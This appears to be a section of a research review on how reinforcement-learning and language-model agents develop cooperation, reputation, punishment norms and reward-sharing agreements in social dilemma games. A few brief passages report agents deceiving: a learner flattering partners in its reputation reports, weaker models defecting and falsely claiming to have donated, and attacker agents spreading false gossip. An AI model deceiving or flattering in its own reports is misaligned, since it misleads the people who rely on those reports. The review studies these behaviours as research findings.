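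The standards that COOPER agents developed do not clearly resemble reciprocity. When every agent could gossip with every other, all ten converged on the same pattern. They tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and to cooperate with partners they had defected against. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, agents at the edge cooperated only some of the time after mutual cooperation, but always cooperated otherwise, even with a partner that had just exploited them. This may be a kind of turn-taking, but it gives a persistent defector little reason to change. A useful test would be to put a constant defector into a trained group and see whether its reputation falls and the others stop helping it.

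### Being seen at the river

To help in Clean Up, players must also decide when to leave the apples and which part of the river to clean. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) studied how reputation affects these choices, using 120 trained agents and 120 people who played the same game in groups of five.

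The agents had a built-in concern for their reputation. Each compared how much pollution it had cleaned with the group's average. For every unit below the average, it lost between 2.4 and 3 reward, about as much as it gained from three apples. For every unit above, it lost only 0.16 to 0.2. In one condition, the players could tell one another apart and see what each had contributed. In the other, they were largely anonymous, so the agents had less information for this comparison.

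Both agents and people cleaned more and earned more when they could identify one another. They also took turns cleaning instead of each looking after their own stretch of river, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. McKee and colleagues found these patterns first in the trained agents and then in the human groups. Turn-taking shares the burden over time, so nobody has to compensate a permanent cleaner.

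The match between agents and people doesn't show that they had the same motive. McKee and colleagues varied whether people were identifiable, not how much they cared about their reputations. Players could also fine one another, losing 4 points themselves to take 40 from the target, and it is easier to fine a free-rider or return a favour when you know who did what. The trained agents would lose reward for falling behind even if no other agent responded to their reputations, so the experiment is better evidence of what a concern for reputation does than of how it arises.

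### Learning what the group punishes

A group can also uphold a standard by penalising those who break it. Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents that work out the standard by watching whom others punish. Their Classifier Norm Model has three main parts:

1. **A public record.** Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another with a punishing beam, the record shows what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
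2. **A classifier.** Each agent trains a neural network on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what it sees.
3. **A motive to conform.** An agent gets extra reward for zapping another when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for zapping when the classifier predicts approval.

Nothing in these parts specifies what the group should punish. At first, agents often zap one another by chance or to compete for food. If they happen to zap one kind of behaviour slightly more often, the classifiers learn this pattern, the motive makes all the agents zap that behaviour more, and they learn to avoid it. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

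They tested the model in two games where agents must share work and agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green, so they disagree about what to plant. They would also rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and grey usually means it has been free-riding.

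Agents with the model coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners in both games, even after counting their penalties. They didn't zap less overall, so the benefit must have come from zapping different targets. In the berry game, they were more likely to zap agents that free-rode or planted the wrong colour. This is the closest result so far to a norm in the sense used here, because the agents share a pattern, each has learned what the others disapprove of, and they respond to those who depart from it. The classifier resembles Bicchieri's normative expectations, although the designers built in the motivation to act on them.

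The same process can settle on a bad norm. In some runs, agents happened to plant more blue berries early on, and the group went on to enforce blue, which no agent preferred. A red berry is worth 2 to half the group and 1 to the rest, for an average of 1.5, while a blue berry is worth 1 to everyone. If both colors grow equally fast, the group earns a third less under the blue norm than it would under a red one. But an agent that starts planting red gets zapped, and its planting alone hardly makes red grow any faster. Vinitsky and colleagues caution that in some games the model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

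Rules that benefit nobody may still make it easier for agents to learn whom to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe earlier work by Raphael Köster and colleagues in which agents wrongly punished others less often when their world also contained such "silly rules".

The results also depended on when the classifiers stopped learning. Vinitsky and colleagues froze them after 50 million steps. Without the freeze, the Clean Up groups improved quickly and then declined. One possible reason is that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier's training data no longer include misbehaviour, so it stops classifying misbehaviour as disapproved, much as the LIO harvester forgot that missed shots at the waste were worthless. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed did better than ordinary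 learners but worse than those with the full public record.

### Who pays for punishment?

Costly punishment raises the *second-order free-rider problem*, the same dilemma that made cooperation collapse in Dong and colleagues' public goods game. Punishing those who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level, because that punishment is also costly. Alternatively, everyone can pay into a punishment fund before the game. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that this exposes those who don't contribute to the fund even when there is nobody to punish.

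Reputation avoids much of the problem because refusing to help punishes the other agent and saves the punisher c. Under stern judging, the refusal also protects the punisher's own reputation. But somebody still has to judge accurately, and agents may have little reason to. Lin and colleagues' learner chose both whom to help and what to report about others. Some of its partners gave more when their own reputations were high, so it had a reason to flatter them. When each pair met only once in each role, it came to report the same thing about everybody, though it still distinguished between partners when deciding whom to help.

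Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether reputation can make costly punishment worthwhile. Five agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under reputation rules fixed by the designers. Cooperating raises an agent's public reputation by 1, defecting lowers it by 1, punishing a defector raises it by 2 and punishing a cooperator lowers it by 3. In some versions, agents can choose partners by reputation. The experiments compare *direct punishment*, where agents punish their own partners, with *third-party punishment*, where an agent outside the pair decides whether to punish. Each setting ran for 2,000 episodes and was repeated 20 times.

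An agent that punishes another loses 10 in reward, and its target loses 3. If the target had defected, the punisher gets some reward back. When the punisher got back 7, for a net loss of 3, agents never learned to punish and no population learned to cooperate, even with reputations and a choice of partners. When it got back 12, for a net gain of 2, every population learned to cooperate. The second scheme in effect rewards agents for punishing defectors, as if the punisher took 3 from the defector and kept 2.

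The failure is clear, but the punisher's own loss may have contributed to it. Even with the refund of 7, a punisher lost as much as its target. With the fines McKee and colleagues used, the target lost ten times as much as the punisher. If punishers had lost less, reputation might have made up for their loss.

With the bounty in place, the mechanisms had different strengths:

- **Both kinds of punishment together** produced the most cooperation and did so fastest, but always left the group with the lowest total reward by the end, because agents had twice as many chances to punish and continued to punish some cooperators.
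- **Third-party punishment alone** led to slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, but it also never eliminated the punishment of cooperators.
- **Direct punishment** started badly, with agents mostly punishing cooperators. They later learned to punish almost only defectors, and then to punish rarely. This gave the group its highest total reward, especially when agents could also choose their partners.

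Reputation without punishment or partner choice was not enough for cooperation in these experiments.

The Classifier Norm Model deals differently with the reward an agent loses by punishing. Its agents are motivated to punish in line with the group, so they do not need to recover the loss from the game. LR2's judges lose no reward, since the training program reduces the reward of a neighbour they rate badly. In each case the designers dealt with the loss from punishing and left the agents to learn whom to punish.

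### Rewards for contributors

Most of this evidence concerns penalties. Vinitsky and colleagues note that their model could treat a reward as a sign of approval, but they studied only punishment, as most research on sanctions and norms has. Dasgupta and Musolesi reward agents for punishing defectors, not for cooperating. LR2 reduces the rewards of agents with poor reputations, and McKee and colleagues' agents lose reward mainly for contributing less than average.

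The donation game comes closest to compensation, because an agent that gives up c to help somebody can later receive b from a stranger who knows about it. The match is only partial, because under stern judging and simple standing an agent can also earn a good reputation by refusing to help a bad partner, without giving anything up. Image scoring ties the help an agent receives most closely to its past sacrifices, but Chiva Gil's learners stopped cooperating under that rule.

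A norm of paying contributors would probably be harder to sustain than a norm of punishing free-riders. When punishment succeeds, agents have fewer reasons to punish one another. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, punishment fell as cooperation rose. But when payments succeed, more agents clean the river, and the rest have to pay more of them. None of these studies tested whether a group of learners would come to expect such payments from its members, or penalise a harvester that didn't pay.

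## Reciprocity among language-model agents

Learners that start with random behaviour must learn by trial and error that they benefit from helping those who help others. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about favours, free-riders and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a researcher can explain a new game to it in a paragraph. It can therefore reciprocate from the first round, but it may be drawing on its training data rather than learning reciprocity from the game.

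"Learning" also has several meanings here. In most experiments the model's weights never change, and an agent adapts only by reading the history of play in its prompt. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), for example, language models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies and responded within a few rounds when a partner changed its strategy. In other experiments, agents write down their strategies and pass them to a new generation of agents. Only a few train the weights on rewards from the game, which is what "learning" has meant so far in this report.

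### Strategies passed between generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let strategies evolve in a version of the donation game. Twelve agents each start with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor gives away any share of what it has, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice. Agents would end with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gave everything.

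Each agent begins by writing its strategy in one sentence. Before giving, a donor sees what share the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what share the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After the game, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and the game starts again. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

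The models, now well out of date, behaved very differently from one another. Cooperation rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved before collapsing. How much agents gave at the start seems to have mattered. First-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the two Claude runs that failed, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group starting below some threshold inevitably ends in mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists.

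The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40% and then roughly match the gifts it saw. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62%, gave most weight to the recipient's last gift, and cut its donation to anyone who had given less than 24%. Cooperation rose less when donors could see only one step back instead of three.

The rise in cooperation could come from a norm evolving through selection, or from a model drifting towards generosity each time it rewrites a strategy. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Drift towards generosity would raise cooperation even if selection had no effect, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes the control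 their study lacks, a condition without selection, but in a market rather than the donation game.

### Paying contributors or punishing free-riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents reward or punish one another. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between two groups, one with sanctions and one without. Each then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The project multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among the group's members.

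Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend to reward or penalize each other. A reward transfers 1 token from the giver to the receiver, and it counts as compensation if the receiver earned it by contributing. A penalty takes 1 token from the member who imposes it and 3 from the target.

Compensation could work well here. If all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets back 4.6 and loses 15.4, while each of the other six gains 4.6. If each of them paid the contributor 3 tokens, the contributor would come out ahead by 2.6 and everyone else by 1.6.

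The human figures below come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Agents | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Penalties per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
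| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model used more rewards than penalties, whereas people used more penalties. This is the closest result so far to agents choosing to pay contributors. But the ratio doesn't show who received the rewards. If all seven agents reward one another equally, the transfers cancel out, and a free-rider gains as much from them as a contributor.

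The five models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring cooperation and may undermine it. The agents' explanations fit this conclusion, since agents from groups where cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than agents from groups where it collapsed. But o3-mini contributed more, on average, when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that reasoning is not harmful in itself. This evidence is weak because o3-mini had only one run at high effort, while most models had five.

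Punishment has mostly worked badly among language models, although it often sustains cooperation among people. In a variant of Vallinder and Hughes's game, an agent could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of another's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so the gain must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance.

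*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a punishment stage slightly lowered language models' contributions to a public good but raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. Models often punished the agents that contributed most, which undermines punishment as an incentive to contribute, although a model with 32 billion parameters targeted low contributors. The study treats this as a secondary result that needs replication.

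*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found the same problem in a wider test. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two small Qwen models never punished, and their contributions stayed the same. Without punishment, people usually contribute less over the rounds, but only one of twelve models showed this decline.

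### How gossip sustained giving

The suspicion that reasoning undermines cooperation needs revising in light of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its donation game, agents again alternate between giving and receiving and never meet a partner twice, but only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, so everyone else depends on gossip.

After each meeting, the recipient sends the whole group a message about how the donor behaved. It uses its own words and chooses one of five tones, some approving and some critical. Before its next decision, each agent reads the message log, recalls its own experience and reflects on how to earn more.

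Suppose agents help anyone who has not been reported for defecting. A donor that gives loses c now but keeps its good name, so it receives b in the next round, which is worth γb now if the discount factor is γ. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γb is greater than c. Without gossip, nobody learns what the donor did, so giving is a loss. Giving is also a loss if everyone knows when the game will end, because the last donor gains nothing by giving, so the donor before it gains nothing either, and so on back to the first round.

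Zhu and colleagues tested eight models five times each in a game with no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often agents gave.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
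| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

With gossip, reasoning models and chat models gave about equally often. They differed when giving wasn't in the giver's interest. Reasoning models gave nothing without gossip, and very little even with gossip if the game had a known end, while some chat models kept giving. So whether the reasoning models cooperated seems to have depended on their incentives. They were also more likely to criticise a defector openly, while chat models mostly made neutral remarks.

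Agents can use gossip to punish defectors without lowering their own payoffs. But the recipient has no obvious incentive to report truthfully, and universal defection remains an equilibrium if nobody believes the reports. Zhu and colleagues tried to exploit this weakness by adding two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism. In most cases the other agents checked the gossip against their own experience and earned more than the attackers. When donors could also report on themselves, strong reasoning models stayed honest, while weaker ones sometimes defected and claimed to have donated.

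Replacing the messages with a bare 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the researchers told the agents which number meant "good". Even then, several models did worse than with words. Earlier learning agents also had difficulty agreeing on what their reputation labels meant. Language models can avoid this problem because "selfish" and "generous" already mean much the same thing to all of them. This makes gossip effective, but it also means that the agents had a large part of the norm before they began interacting.

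### Agreeing on payments

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether language models can arrange to compensate one another. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game and the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 added to each payoff. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

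In a single round without any help, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether it reasoned or not. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners and see their new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's partners.
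- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Each player proposes a set of payments that depend on what everyone does. The players vote on the proposals, and the winner takes effect if all accept it.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

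| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, full record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the agents proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One such proposal is enough for the whole group, and once it is in force an agent doesn't have to guess whether its partners are trustworthy. These agents wrote their own contracts, whereas Christoffersen and colleagues' reinforcement learners needed ones that the researchers had designed by hand for each game. As before, the game itself enforced the payments.

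Models benefited unevenly from contracts. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if all players had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when it played against models that occasionally defected.

Reputation had a surprisingly weak effect, given how well gossip worked, because the models punished defection but didn't reward cooperation. They defected against recent defectors at least 80% of the time, but they were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

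A shorter future is probably not the reason, because the models cooperated more under reputation when further rounds were less likely. Two other differences seem more important. Zhu and colleagues' agents read verdicts as well as records, so they did not have to judge for themselves whether an earlier defection was justified. All the agents in each of those groups also used the same model, while Tewolde and colleagues mixed models that might judge the same record differently. Testing gossip in mixed groups would help separate these explanations.

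### Payoff size, language and the model's maker

Rescaling all the payoffs hardly disrupted Altmann and colleagues' exchange protocol, but it affects language models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each between two copies of the same model. They used ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original penalties, and wrote the prompts in five languages.

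| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Cooperation changed most at the smallest payoffs, and the direction varied by model. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as they grew. The language of the prompt affected both the level of cooperation and how much it changed with payoff size. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward, so inexact translation may account for some of the difference between languages.

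Han and colleagues also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok never did. The cause is not clear from the data, but one possible reason is that the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who confesses, which in this game means defecting.

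Agents did not reciprocate much in these games either. An agent's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Larger reasoning models may reciprocate more. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did.

A model's developer may affect how often it cooperates more than its size or reasoning ability does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde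 and colleagues' unmodified games, when told to maximise its own points. A cooperation rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it is a poor guide to what the same model will do in other settings.

### Training on the game's own rewards

Training a model further on its own reward might also remove its cooperative habits. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), using several open models and three two-player games. They removed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the actions A and B to make it harder for the models to recall their training data.

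In another of the games, two agents divide up items that they value differently. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 and 5. If the second agent claims none, the first gets all ten, worth 100. The second agent gives up 5 so that the first gains 50, and the first may do the same in return when the values are reversed. The third game uses a single kind of item and lets the agents send messages before they make their claims.

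Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models greedy in all three games, just as small networks had become greedy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. What the models had learned from human text did not prevent this. GPT-OSS-120B, which had not undergone this reinforcement learning, cooperated enough at low reasoning effort for the greedy agents to exploit it.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA that is cheap enough for large models. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment adds another term:

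β × γ × (the partner's advantage now) × (the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages),

where β sets how much the term counts. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive, and training strengthens actions that benefit the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training strengthens actions that hurt the partner.

The trained agents cooperated with each other and stopped when a partner was greedy. When the researchers froze one of them and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of exploiting it. Training requires access to both agents' rewards, but the finished agent sees only what any player would see. The reciprocity is partly designed, since the extra term favours returning good for good and harm for harm. The agents still had to learn which words and claims would have those effects.

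Training on a collective reward does not guarantee cooperation either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained this way and reports tests of a smaller version at several points during its training. In a public goods game, the smaller version contributed 81% of its endowment at step 100 but only 31% at step 150, and then partly recovered. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, although penalties backfired in most of the other tests.

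In a Stag Hunt, the same model chose the stag less and less often after step 100. Its written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not to self-interest. If that reasoning reflects how it chose, the model moved away from the stag to avoid the risk of hunting it alone rather than out of greed.

### Norms without a payoff table

Most of these agents knew exactly how their actions earned points. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld that information, partly to keep models from retrieving a known strategy. Agents fish in a shared lake without knowing how effort becomes catch or how quickly the fish recover. In each round they choose their effort, may give up some of their payoff to punish someone, and see how others have fared. They then propose rules in plain language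 and vote for one, and everyone sees the winning rule in the next round. A group survives until the stock collapses or the first agent starves, up to 50 rounds.

Each agent started with either an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one. When fish recovered slowly, altruistic beliefs helped groups of larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, survive longer. When fish recovered quickly, altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes starved because they caught too little. In this fast-recovery setting, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit because it revised its rules as conditions changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o kept to cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds.

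Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up. Groups with neither a vote nor information about how others had done lasted 16 rounds on average. Those with only the information lasted 18, and those with only the vote lasted 27. An explicit shared rule therefore helped more than the chance to copy successful neighbours, who may have succeeded by overfishing. All the groups could still punish, so the comparison doesn't show how much punishment contributed.

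### Whose stakes are they?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that most such experiments reveal less about language models than they appear to. A norm needs a stake, something that agents act as if they care about and that others can affect, and in these games the experimenter supplies it. Vallinder and Hughes told agents that their goal was to finish with as many units as possible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal, but their prompt named the public goods game, which a model probably recognises. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the results follow largely from the payoffs. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form based on what they already act as if they care about.

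The term *emulated stakes* refers to tendencies that models pick up from human text and later training. For example, Masumori and Ikegami told agents in a simulated world that they would die if their energy ran out, but did not tell them to stay alive. Many agents still abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a pattern of behaviour is a norm. First, behaviour must become more uniform across the group. Second, the pattern must disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish each other, unless the group upheld it earlier and its members have internalised it. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different patterns, since otherwise the structure of the game determines the outcome.

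The gossip experiments do well on the second test, because giving almost vanished without gossip. They do less well on the third, because DeepSeek's reasoning model gave every time in all five runs, which suggests the game and the model together allowed only one outcome. The behavior of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents is a better candidate for a norm, since some runs reached cooperation and others did not.

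That variation is also the best reply to Anagnou and Salge. If payoffs largely determined the results, Claude and GPT-4o would not have moved in opposite directions under identical rules, and Grok's cooperation would not have more than tripled when only the size of the numbers changed. Supplying the stakes does not completely hide a model's own tendencies, and it may make differences between models easier to see because everything else is the same.

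Critics could also object that many deployed agents will have assigned goals, such as getting their owner the lowest price. Anagnou and Salge answer that real instructions are usually vaguer than a payoff table. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" may also try to help the supplier's agent, and it has no score for weighing the two. They concede that experiments on people specify payoffs too, but we know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models act as if they care about.

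Gupta and colleagues partly answered the objection by hiding the payoffs, but their agents still started with beliefs that the researchers had written and could still starve. Anagnou and Salge propose going further by studying groups whose members can reward and punish each other. Researchers would give the same agents vague instructions in one condition and explicit payoffs in another, and compare models before and after fine-tuning. Anagnou and Salge also recommend measuring what the agents do rather than what they write, because a language model may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

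## How much self-interest agents can keep

Payments, contracts and sanctions reward or penalize particular actions. Agents can instead agree in advance to share what they earn, which gives each an interest in the others' success. They often don't have to share everything to have a reason to cooperate, and in simple games a short calculation gives the most they can keep for themselves.

### Reward exchange

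Willis and colleagues analyse an agreement they call *reward exchange*. Every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. If agent i earns rᵢ from the game, it ends up with

s × rᵢ + (1 − s) × (sum of the other agents' rewards) / (n − 1).

The exchange is zero-sum. At s = 1, agents share nothing. At s = 1/n, every agent weights all agents' rewards equally, which amounts to a common reward.

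With two agents, this is the same mixture of rewards that teammates had in Baker's training episodes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, cooperating changes A's payoff by 2 − 3s, so A gains by cooperating if s is below 2/3.

If each agent keeps 60%, for example, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.8, −1.2 |
| A defects | −1.2, −1.8 | −2, −2 |

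Each agent now gains 0.2 by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel and each ends up with −1. Sharing 40% of their reward therefore leaves these agents no worse off, except that they can no longer gain by defecting.

The limit of 2/3 is the game's self-interest level, s*. It doesn't change if every payoff is multiplied by ten or raised by the same amount. Unlike MATE's designers, agents therefore don't have to choose a payment that suits the scale of the game. They must still value reward in the same units, and something must hold them to the agreement.

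The self-interest level is a strict measure because it requires cooperating to be the better choice whatever the other agents do. Two agents that play tit-for-tat can cooperate while keeping all their reward, provided each expects the other to reciprocate. Reward exchange also works in a single round between strangers.

### Why larger groups must share more

In a linear public goods game, each of n agents has one unit to contribute or keep. The game multiplies the contributions by k, a number between 1 and n, and divides the result equally. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back k/n, while each of the others also gets k/n. With reward exchange, contributing changes an agent's payoff by

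s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)(k/n) = k/n − s.

An agent therefore benefits from contributing if s is below k/n. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, k was 1.6 and a full group had seven members, so the agents could have kept just under 23% of their reward. With fourteen members, they could have kept only about 11%. A contribution produces the same total benefit in both groups, but each member of the larger group gets a smaller share, so each agent's reward must depend more on what the others receive. If k grew in proportion to group size, the threshold would not change.

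Exchange can also partly resolve a dilemma. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a public goods game where contributions up to a certain amount earn a high multiplier and anything beyond it earns a lower one. With seven agents and multipliers of 3 and 1.6, agents that keep between 23% and 43% of their reward contribute only up to that amount. They contribute everything only if they keep less than 23%.

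### Who affects whom

Equal exchange is wasteful when agents share reward with others that cannot affect them. Suppose seven agents stand in a ring, and cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives 2 to the next agent only. Under equal exchange, a cooperating agent receives only a sixth of what that neighbour shares, so it gains only if s, the fraction of its own reward each agent keeps, is below 1/4. If each agent instead shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, the limit rises to 2/3, whatever the size of the ring.

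Willis and colleagues define the *general self-interest level* for agreements in which agents can give different partners different shares of their reward. It is the largest share of its own reward that the agent keeping the least can keep while cooperating remains the better choice for everyone. The table applies their formulas to groups in which each agent plays this report's Prisoner's Dilemma with some or all of the others.

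| Who affects whom | Limit with equal exchange | Limit with unequal transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent affects only the next in a ring | 2/(n + 1) | 2/3 |
| Agents stand in a circle, and effects halve with each step | 2/(n + 1) | Falls towards 1/3 as the group grows |
| Every agent affects all the others equally | 2/(n + 1) | 2/(n + 1) |
| One central agent affects all the others, who affect only it | 2/(n + 1) | 2/(n + 1) |

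In the circle, large groups do best if agents share reward only with their two nearest neighbours. More distant agents also affect each agent slightly, but they already have enough reason to cooperate because their own neighbours share reward with them. When everyone affects everyone equally, agents can't limit sharing in this way.

The central agent must give every other agent a reason to cooperate, so it can keep less as the group grows. The other agents must give away more than the central agent needs as an incentive, because keeping the surplus would tempt them to defect. They can send this surplus to the central agent or to one another, so the same self-interest level can lead to very different final payoffs.

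In less regular games, a computer can find the best transfers using linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. For one three-agent game with no obvious pattern, the limit was 36% with equal exchange and 49% with unequal transfers. But the method has to check every combination of actions. In Willis and colleagues' tests, each extra agent roughly tripled the computing time, which reached 86 seconds with 17 agents.

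An agreement like this is simpler than a contract that sets a price for each action, because the agents settle the proportions once, before play. But an agent may still have reason to refuse. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4, and each gets 3 if both swerve. A driver who already expects the other to swerve would lose 1 by joining an agreement that makes both swerve.

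### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) uses a similar measure. It adds α times the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium.

Apt and Schäfer measure the temptation to abandon that outcome by dividing what an agent gains from each profitable deviation by what the group loses. If only one outcome has the highest total, the selfishness level is the largest of these ratios. In the running dilemma, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the total from −2 to −3, so the level is 1. In the linear public goods game, the level is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1).

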